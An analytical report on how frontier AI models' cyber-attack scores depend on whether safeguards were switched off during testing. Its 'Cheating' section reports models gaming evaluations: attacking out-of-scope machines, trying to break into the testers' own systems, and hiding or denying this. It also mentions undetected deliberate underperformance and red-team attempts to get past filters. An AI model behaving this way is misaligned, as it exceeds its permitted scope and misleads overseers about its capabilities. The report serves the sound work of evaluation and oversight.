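UK AISI attributes the change for Mythos Preview to a newer checkpoint, and warns that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates. The counts from The Last Ones are weak evidence by themselves that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and nine of the 20 runs succeeded overall, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement.

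UK AISI doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5. It may have rerun the test, used a different checkpoint or corrected the earlier count, but the difference is small enough that it could also be chance. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will complete exactly two runs out of ten in about 28% of such tests, and exactly three in about 25%. Both figures are compatible with the same underlying skill, and neither is a precise measure of it.

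Neither UK AISI's April post on Mythos Preview nor its May post on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 names the safeguard configuration. In April, UK AISI wrote only that it had "explicitly directed" Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access. Digital Watch doesn't name a configuration for GPT-5.5 either, but it repeats UK AISI's warning that the results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately. It later said that testers commonly disable filters, so both models probably ran without them. Both models completed whole attacks, so any remaining protections can't have blocked every run, though they could have stopped some of the runs that failed.

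A small token budget can also make a model seem less capable than it is. To compare models over several years, UK AISI estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that each can complete 80% of the time. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of the budget for a range. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded this trend even with the cap. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once UK AISI lifted the cap. UK AISI keeps the cap because without it the models solve so many tasks that it can't calculate a limit on the length they can complete.

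### Kimi K3 and the American models

In July 2026 the two institutes were much clearer about what they had tested. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th, after which anyone could download and alter it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with closed American models, which were run "with system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals and enable measurement of maximal capabilities". The institutes noted that the public versions of those models have the safeguards on. Kimi K3 kept its own safeguards, but these didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

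One of the tests was ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test that Carnegie Mellon University developed and OpenAI also uses. It covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The lower levels include crashing the program and reading or writing memory that should be off limits. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

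| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, steps reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten runs, while the two best American models had done so six and seven times. Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model for hacking, which reached step 11 on average. UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, they ran only some of their tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall rating on ExploitBench alone.

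These results are fairly convincing as a ranking of ability, because the gaps are large and any remaining bias probably favours Kimi K3. The American models may still have refused some steps, so helpful-only versions might have done even better.

The results don't show which model would give a member of the public more help with hacking. Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to what its users could get, because its safeguards were on and made little difference. The 28.5 steps come from versions that the public can't use. The public releases could complete anywhere from zero to 28.5 steps, depending on how soon their filters block the attempt.

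Even infrequent blocks by safeguards could reverse the order. Suppose that an American model would always reach about step 28 without safeguards, and that a block ends the run. If the chance of a block at each step were a little under 4%, the model would reach step 17 on average, the same as Kimi K3. With a higher chance, it would fall behind Kimi K3 despite being more capable at hacking. Real filters probably don't block at a constant rate, and a determined user would try again after a block, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the comparison is to blocking.

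Kimi K3 scored zero on arbitrary code execution, however, which suggests that a user would not get a complete browser exploit from it. Even if safeguards blocked every working exploit from the American model, the two models would only tie, and the American model would still be ahead if a single exploit got through.

The institutes also write that "four publicly released closed-weight models" have finished The Last Ones. That phrase describes the models, which the institutes may have tested with safeguards off, so the result doesn't show that customers of those four products can run such an attack.

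For an open-weight model, the tested version and the available version are nearly the same. UK AISI found that safeguards barely affected its tests of such models earlier that month. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering compiled software, and UK AISI retried those tasks a few times until the model complied. Retrying is better than any of the scoring formulas because it replaces refusals with real attempts, but it works only if the model doesn't refuse every time.

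UK AISI estimated from those tests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. That estimate also depends on configuration, because any safeguards that held back the closed models would have made their lead look shorter than it was. UK AISI cares about the lead because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get the same skills without safeguards, so closed models should be measured with their safeguards off.

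### Zero Energy

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident in which its agents acted against real people. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most of those tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). In September, according to its list of posts, AISI published a simulated test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out attacks nobody had asked for. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a cyber evaluation of an unreleased American model since the Kimi K3 assessment, which is consistent with the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing its research.

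The most recent British results come from UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, which reported tests of three OpenAI models on a new range called Zero Energy. UK AISI says in the abstract that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and warns that the results don't describe how the models perform with those safeguards on, as they are for the public. The term "cyber safeguards" doesn't make clear whether the models kept their refusal training. In July, UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models, and it probably did the same here.

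Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, does not have weak defences or a route through them that its designers put there on purpose. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows domains, for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The models had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator, and were given no guidance beyond that goal.

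| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. UK AISI had spent five months building the range, and a model solved it on the first attempt.

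If refusal training was still in place for the two Astra models, it can't have lowered their success counts, because they succeeded in every run they completed, though it might have slowed them. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, and the reason is less clear because a refusal looks the same as a failure. Lack of skill is the more likely explanation. In OpenAI's tests without production filters, Sol resisted fewer adversarial hacking prompts than GPT-6 Astra did, so it would be odd if refusals had stopped Sol but not Astra.

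The network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. No human or AI security team was watching it. UK AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started closer to their target than UK AISI had intended. On the other hand, UK AISI gave the models no internet access. It considers the results a minimum, and believes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them.

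That description needs qualifying because of the router mistake. Without the mistake, the models would have had to break into the outward-facing machines first, and nobody has yet measured whether they could. UK AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in the next version. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

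### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, just as refusals can make it look less capable. UK AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its July 2026 analysis of its own cyber tests, found that every model studied had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't part of the exercise, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer.

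In one case, UK AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have worked against a less secure system.

UK AISI used another AI model to read the records of each run and flag attempts to cheat. This monitor misses some attempts, so the institute treats its figures as a minimum. It also asked the models directly about cheating, but they didn't consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help, since they often cheated without mentioning it there. UK AISI also didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

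The main protection against cheating in the published scores is that staff read the transcripts by hand. UK AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any capability result it has published. That is reassuring about obvious cheating, but reviewers may not have recognised every shortcut. Checking transcripts is also getting harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, and even if much of that was the model rereading its own earlier work, few people could check it line by line. The testing organisation METR had to treat its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with caution because of cheating.

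Turning off outside filters shouldn't change how often a model tries to cheat, because the model stays the same. A helpful-only model might behave differently. UK AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and thinks that the details of training, including alignment training, account for much of the variation. If a developer leaves out part of that training to make a helpful-only version, it may refuse less and cheat either more or less often than the model on sale, so a tester would have to check both versions.

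### The missing half of the comparison

To measure the safeguard gap, a tester would run the same checkpoint twice on the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget, once with protections off and once as released to the public. The institutes didn't report such a pair of runs for any of these tests. For Kimi K3 and Zero Energy, they measured American models with protections off and told readers that the public versions differ, but didn't measure by how much.

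The 2024 reports come close to testing the same model before and after release, apparently by accident. In November, the institutes reported scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) from before its release. For the o1 report in December, they ran the version of Sonnet then on sale for comparison.

| Test | Before release | Version on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35.0% |
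| Cybench, average over single attempts | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| UK AISI, technical non-expert tasks | 90% | 90% |
| UK AISI, apprentice tasks | 36% | 46% |

The released version scored the same or slightly higher on every measure. If Anthropic had relaxed any protections for the early tests, the change made no visible difference to the scores. But the institutes don't say that it had, and they adjusted their own software between the two rounds of tests. Over the same period, GPT-4o's score on single Cybench attempts rose by two points, although OpenAI had released the model months before. Both rounds also predate the cyber classifiers that now do much of the blocking, so they don't show how large the gap is in 2026.

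Money is unlikely to be the reason for leaving out the second run. UK AISI's price was about $85 per attempt at The Last Ones, so ten more would cost about $850, and runs that a filter stopped early would cost less. Staff time is probably a bigger expense, and a developer might have to agree not to ban the tester's account partway through. The result would also soon be out of date, because developers can change their filters at any time without releasing a new model.

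The institutes advise governments on what attackers may soon be able to do, including attackers who will never face a developer's filters, so it is reasonable for them to test with safeguards off. But the same result is misleading when people use it to describe a product. Headlines about Zero Energy said that OpenAI's models had cracked the test, and a GPT-6 Astra customer could easily take that to mean the model they use.

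## Which model versions lie behind developers' published cyber scores

Developers publish their models' hacking scores in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. In its cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that safeguards were off during its cyber tests, but not exactly which safeguards. In the overview of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives the model its top hacking rating but doesn't say which version the rating is based on.

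### Five tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The company says it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, so any hacking skill it has probably came from general improvement. Anthropic ran five capability tests on the model and compared the results with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which was then Anthropic's strongest model for hacking.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's wording on safeguards |
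|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | "production safety interventions are disabled" |
| OSS-Fuzz, programs fully hijacked | 0 | 4 | 13 | "all safeguards turned off" |
| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | "default security mitigations turned off" |
| CyScenarioBench, average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | As for Firefox 147 |
| ExploitGym, exploits of known flaws | Lowest | Middle | Highest | As for Firefox 147 |

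On ExploitBench, Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of the 41 browser flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt. It ran one version of the test without interruptions and another in which the testing software sent a reminder to keep trying whenever the model stopped early. The reminders raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 possible stages. A model may stop because it is stuck or because it declines to continue, and a reminder can help in either case. The total of 99 complete exploits counts successful attempts across both versions of the test, so it isn't comparable with the "20 of 41" flaws that UK AISI and CAISI reported for American models.

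OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find a flaw in open-source software without clues and then exploit it. Anthropic used about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Opus 5 found at least a crash on 79.4% of them, close to Mythos 5's 80% and about twice Opus 4.8's 38.5%. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning a crash into control of the program.

The Firefox 147 test measures whether a model can turn a browser crash into an exploit that steals a secret. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, built the test from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found. It leaves out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack, so a successful exploit isn't a complete attack on a real browser.

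CyScenarioBench, from the testing firm Irregular, consists of multi-stage attacks with monitoring and simulated employees. ExploitGym covers 869 known flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when each had two hours per task. After each success, a model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Anthropic used the model being tested for this check, so lenient checking would inflate that model's score.

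### What "safeguards off" leaves on

onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, claims that Anthropic attached the same disclosure to every cyber test of Opus 5. The blog post lists four tests. The fifth, ExploitBench, has a disclosure too, in the main text. The claim is therefore right about all five tests, but the wording differs from test to test, and this makes it harder to tell what Anthropic removed.

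Anthropic's phrase "our default security mitigations" probably refers to its own protections against misuse, because it says "our" and uses "mitigations" in that sense elsewhere in the same chapter. These protections are a probe that reads the model's activations on all traffic and a classifier that decides whether to block whatever the probe flags. Switching them off produces a classifiers-off configuration. The phrase could also refer to defences in the software under attack, since ExploitGym can run with or without standard defences such as randomised memory addresses, and the Firefox test lacks a sandbox.

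Anthropic doesn't say whether the version of Opus 5 it used in its cyber tests kept its refusal training, but it probably did. The company's general rule is that results come from the final checkpoint unless it says otherwise. The biology chapter lists a helpful-only version among those tested, but the cyber chapter uses that term only for a different model, which plays the attacker in a test of Opus 5's safeguards.

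The phrase "all safeguards turned off" is evidence that the model was helpful-only, because Anthropic defines a helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards". But the company also uses such language for models that still refuse. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", then reports that refusals were a problem in some of its biology tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic would not have needed that snapshot if "no safeguards" had meant no refusal training.

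Even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. For such a model, the three formulas for scoring refusals therefore produce nearly, but not always exactly, the same score.

General rules at the front of a card are less reliable than a label on each score. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that evaluations include safeguards unless specified otherwise, but in the ExploitBench passage it describes them as disabled "as elsewhere in this card". In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states at the start of the risk chapter that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, but two pages later it explains that several scores came from the earlier one.

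### Could leftover refusals have changed the results?

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of refusals in the cyber tests, but the Firefox results limit how much refusals could have lowered the scores. Opus 5 made no progress in 32 of its 250 attempts. If all 32 were refusals and each would otherwise have produced a working exploit, its score would rise from 131 to 163, or 65%, still far below Mythos 5's 88%. Opus 4.8 made no progress in 78 attempts. The same generous assumption would raise its score from 22 to 100, or 40%, still below the 52% that Opus 5 achieved.

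Refusals at the start of an attempt therefore can't explain the order of the three models. The calculation doesn't cover attempts in which a model made partial progress and then declined to finish. Opus 5 had 87 attempts that ended partway, and Anthropic doesn't say why.

The OSS-Fuzz ranking is less certain. Opus 5 scored zero on about 170 targets and needed only nine more complete hijacks to match Mythos 5. Refusals could in principle account for all nine, but Mythos 5 scored zero on almost the same share of targets, which makes it more likely that those targets were simply difficult.

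### Other cyber results for Opus 5

UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, and Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings in the card. The model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts. It reached step 22 of 23 on a newer range called Doing Life, one step further than any earlier model. That network requires signed traffic and has antivirus software on every machine, but it has no active defenders. Opus 5 did not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range.

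The findings for Opus 5 don't list which safeguards were on. UK AISI probably disabled the model's cyber classifiers, since it disabled developers' cyber classifiers in its own exercise later the same month.

Anthropic tested whether an attacker could get past Opus 5's safeguards by using a version with those safeguards in place. The attacker, a helpful-only model, could call Opus 5 up to 400 times, was notified when the filters blocked it, and could go back and try something else. Its tasks included building ransomware, stealing data and exploiting known flaws. Anthropic reports a "very low" success rate. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on a similar set of tasks and completed one. Two other firms, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, completed none.

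These results came from an earlier snapshot, though Anthropic says its safeguards work about equally well across snapshots. They are the card's closest equivalent to a cyber score for the public release. But the tasks differ from those in the five capability tests, so subtracting one set of scores from the other wouldn't show how much the safeguards lower the scores.

### Opus 5.5

In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card, and that it saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The summary doesn't specify which version of the model produced either finding. Anthropic does specify a helpful-only variant, which it describes as having "reduced safety training", for a test in which the model runs a simulated covert influence campaign.

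If Anthropic used the same approach for Opus 5.5 as for Opus 5, the cyber results came from the ordinary model with its filters off. Some of Opus 5.5's lead on the cyber tests could then come from attempting tasks that other models declined. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work.

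The public version handles cyber tasks very differently from the version with the high scores. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did the same earlier with Fable 5, a public model released alongside Mythos 5. A customer who asks Opus 5.5 for a browser exploit will therefore usually get an answer from Opus 4.8, which produced two complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 99 for Opus 5.

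Even Opus 4.8's scores don't measure what a customer would get when a request is rerouted to it. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than the previous model on most of its cyber tests, but only "when operating without safeguards". The answer the customer gets also depends on what Opus 4.8 refuses and what its filters block.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI doesn't name the version it tested in the overview announcing this rating.

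OpenAI probably didn't base its cyber rating on the public release, because that version's filters block the kind of work the rating describes. This inference doesn't settle whether OpenAI used a helpful-only model, an ordinary model with its classifiers off, or a trusted-access configuration. OpenAI does say it used a helpful-only version for its hardest biology tests.

OpenAI is more precise about its refusal tests. It ran its challenging safety prompts on models "without system-level safeguards" to check that the models' own behaviour was acceptable. It also ran the adversarial hacking prompts without the production filters, and Astra resisted 91.5% of them.

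OpenAI warns that the Astra card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. The two scores in the Astra card are therefore better for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol than Sol's launch score, which may belong to a different version of Sol. Using them keeps the testing method more consistent, but doesn't guarantee that both models had the same safeguards.

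### Scores from outside testers

In the summer of 2026, Irregular published assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2. According to onyxdigital, all three models had knowledge of the techniques but struggled to carry out a long attack. Irregular concluded that Muse Spark 1.1 "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape in its current form". In its summary, onyxdigital doesn't say which version of each model Irregular tested.

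The version tested matters a great deal for a reassuring finding like this, because refusals and blocks are especially likely to cut a long attack short. The finding is good evidence of limited ability if Irregular tested Muse Spark with its refusals and filters off, but if it tested the public release, the finding is mainly evidence of what Meta's customers can do with the model.

Irregular reported that Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios and succeeded in an average of 28% of attempts. The 28% is the closer comparison for Mythos 5's 47.0% in the Opus 5 card, which must also be an average over repeated attempts. Anthropic used nine challenges, so the share of challenges solved would have to be a multiple of 11.1%, and 47.0% isn't one. onyxdigital is therefore wrong to argue that the 47.0% is comparable with the 7 of 11. Even with the 28%, the sets of challenges differ in size, and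 Sol's safeguards may have been on.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the Carnegie Mellon researchers who developed ExploitBench found that Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. The article doesn't give the safeguard configuration of either model. Mythos Preview's result clearly shows skill. GPT-5.5's two successes show that it could sometimes do the task, but its other results may reflect some mixture of inability, refusals and blocks.

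### Disclosed and probable versions

None of the disclosures below attributes a cyber capability score to a helpful-only model. The last column is an inference from their wording and each tester's usual practice.

| Model | Cyber result | What the tester disclosed | Most likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's five capability tests | Safeguards or mitigations off | Classifiers-off configuration |
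| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI's three ranges | Early checkpoints, safeguards not stated | Classifiers-off configuration |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attempts to defeat its safeguards | Earlier snapshot, safeguards on | Close to the public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | As good as or better than Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Not stated in the summary | Classifiers-off configuration |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Somewhat better than its predecessor on most tests | "Operating without safeguards" | Classifiers-off configuration |
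| GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating | Not stated in the overview | A reduced-safeguard version, type unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Resisted 91.5% of adversarial hacking prompts | Production safeguards off | Classifiers-off configuration |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% average on Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Not stated in onyxdigital's summary | Unknown |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular's finding of little added threat | Not stated in onyxdigital's summary | Unknown |
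| Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 flaws on ExploitBench | Not stated by The Decoder | Unknown |

### Reading a score with no version attached

A high score is evidence of a model's skill even if the tester doesn't name the version, because refusals and filters can stop a model from completing a task but can't give it an ability it lacks. If an unnamed version writes 100 working exploits, the reader still doesn't know whether a customer could get them.

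A low score is good evidence of weak cyber capability only if the reader knows that the filters were off and how often the model refused. Transcripts or a count of refusals would be enough, even if the developer didn't test a helpful-only model.

Unstated test configurations can distort comparisons between one company's models as well as between developers. Part of an apparent jump in scores from one model to the next could come from a change in refusal training or in which safeguards the tester switched off.

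Safeguards also affect some skills more than others. Anthropic's filters let the public version of Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but block it from developing exploits or looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where the original code isn't available. Opus 5's 79.4% score on OSS-Fuzz, which counts any crash it found, may therefore be closer to what a customer could achieve than its 131 Firefox exploits.

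### Why developers call the scores lower bounds

OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, and UK AISI says that larger token budgets would probably have improved Opus 5's results on the ranges. Anthropic raised ExploitBench's time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that attempts wouldn't run out of time before reaching the turn limit. But Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software and didn't build tools to raise the score, though a determined attacker might build them.

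The testing budget can also limit a score. The Decoder reports that Carnegie Mellon's main run of Mythos Preview cost about $36,400, while a run of GPT-5.5 with almost the same number of attempts cost about $3,100. It suggests that OpenAI might close some of the gap by spending more on compute. This was plausible, but nobody had shown that GPT-5.5 would make good use of a budget twelve times as large.

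Anthropic's cyber scores for Opus 5 may be further below the model's ceiling than its biology scores. For biology, the company tested several snapshots of Opus 5 and the helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of that ceiling. It doesn't say it did this for cyber. Taking the highest score across versions could have raised the cyber scores but not lowered them.

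A model could also underperform on purpose during a cyber test, and removing its filters wouldn't reveal the skill it was hiding. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so, and Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Opus 5 underperforming on purpose.

A lower bound of this kind applies only to the test itself. The same model might score higher with more time, money or help, but it might do worse against a real target. The ExploitBench flaws are public, and its developers acknowledge that models could have learned about them in training, although some of the flaws have no published exploit. The Firefox test has no sandbox, and UK AISI's ranges have no defenders who respond to an attack. Each of these conditions could raise a score above what the model would manage against a live, defended system.

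## What changes when the same model is tested with and without safeguards

Few published cyber tests compare the same model on the same tasks with and without safeguards. The best figures come from OpenAI, which tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of access, and from experiments on older open models.

### "Pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" scores

In late 2024 and early 2025, the usual names for models tested without and with safeguards were "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. A post-mitigation model has refusal training or filters, and is usually the version customers use. The prefix "pre" can mislead, because a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case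 there is no earlier checkpoint without refusals, and the developer has to make a helpful-only model for the tests.

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 gave the fullest early comparison of a model with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues praise its detailed comparison on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but their praise doesn't extend to hacking tests. They found that other developers published at most half of such a comparison. Google tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. It reported that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for the weapons tests, but didn't say how often it still refused. Meta described the models in one of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests.

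Outside testers in that period mostly had versions of models with safeguards on. Government cyber tests now mostly use versions with safeguards removed or reduced, and lack a matching run with safeguards on.

### Standard access and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI comes closest to a full comparison for current models. It tested Astra and Sol on sets of security tasks with standard access and again with Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access configuration for vetted defenders. In one set, the models had to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a particular flaw. Defenders use them to decide which flaws to fix first. Another set covered cyber red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

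| Task set | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% | 85 |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% | 89.6 |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% | 58 |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | 69.5 |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed 100% of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

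We can learn almost nothing about the models' skill from their standard-access scores, which measure what OpenAI permits. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software targets and Sol broke into one. But with standard access, Astra completed slightly fewer tasks than Sol in both sets, so ranking the models by those scores would put them in the wrong order.

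By a rough calculation, standard access permits only a small share of the tasks. The completion rate is the share of tasks the safeguards let through, multiplied by the model's success rate on those tasks. Astra completed 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks with Daybreak Blue, so its success rate on them is at least 92%. If it does about as well on the few tasks that standard access allows, we can divide its 2.4% completion rate under standard access by a success rate of 92% to 100%, which means the safeguards let through between 2.4% and 2.6% of the tasks. The same method gives between 7.4% and 9.6% for red-teaming.

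Unlike a helpful-only model, Daybreak Blue keeps some blocks, so comparing it with standard access may understate how much safeguards lower a model's scores. On proof-of-concept exploits, Astra scored 89.6 points higher with Daybreak Blue than with standard access, and a helpful-only version could add at most another 8 points before reaching 100%. Red-teaming scores could rise further, because Astra failed to complete 23.1% of those tasks even with Daybreak Blue. But the score doesn't show how many it refused, how many the filters blocked and how many were too hard.

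Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completes only 3.5% of the requests in another test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, where a helpful-only model might do far better. OpenAI describes them as "arbitrary cyber requests" and takes the low score as a sign that Daybreak Blue doesn't help with work outside its intended scope. The Astra card doesn't define the test any further, so a reader can't tell how many of the requests are plainly malicious or what partial answers Astra gave. The result is reassuring about the access programme but provides almost no evidence about Astra's skill, because an unrestricted version could complete anything from a few per cent of the requests to all of them.

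These rates also cover only single tasks, whereas an attacker wants to complete a whole attack. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps into something harmful. A user who got help with only a small share of exploit requests, but with most questions about reading code and configuring networks, might still make progress. To measure that, a tester would have to run a whole attack, for example in a cyber range, at both levels of access.

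### When a helpful-only model scores no higher

Removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. OpenAI tested ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra on several biology tasks it uses to look for the most dangerous skills.

| What the model had to predict | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
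| Which animal cells a set of bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Which of five designed proteins binds to its target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did worse on the first task, slightly better on the next two, and the same on the last. Neither version reached a threshold on any task, so the choice of version made no difference to OpenAI's conclusion. The differences between the versions are about as small as those between model generations. On the coronavirus task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43, between the two versions of Astra.

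Testing a helpful-only model can help show whether refusals explain a low score. On the protein-binding task, ordinary Astra and its helpful-only version both scored zero, while Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's stricter refusal training is therefore unlikely to explain its lower score. The cause may lie in the test. OpenAI is retiring it, partly because some earlier checkpoints had worked out from a label left in the testing software that each question had only one right answer.

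SecureBio also found little difference between the ordinary and helpful-only checkpoints on one task. Both designed usable proteins within the limits on time and computing power, which no model SecureBio had tested before could do.

There are good reasons to doubt that cyber tests would give the same result. The biology tasks in the table look like ordinary data analysis, and the standard version of Astra seems to have attempted them. Removing refusals can't raise scores much if the model rarely refused. OpenAI gives no helpful-only score for the laboratory quiz on which Astra refused 16 of 60 questions. The helpful-only biology scores therefore come from the tests where refusals probably had the least effect.

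Safeguards stop the public version of Astra on almost all the cyber proof-of-concept tasks, so a helpful-only version with its filters off would almost certainly beat it by a wide margin. It is less clear whether the helpful-only version would also beat the ordinary model with its filters off. That depends on how many hacking tasks the ordinary model refuses by itself, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate the model's refusals from blocks by the filters.

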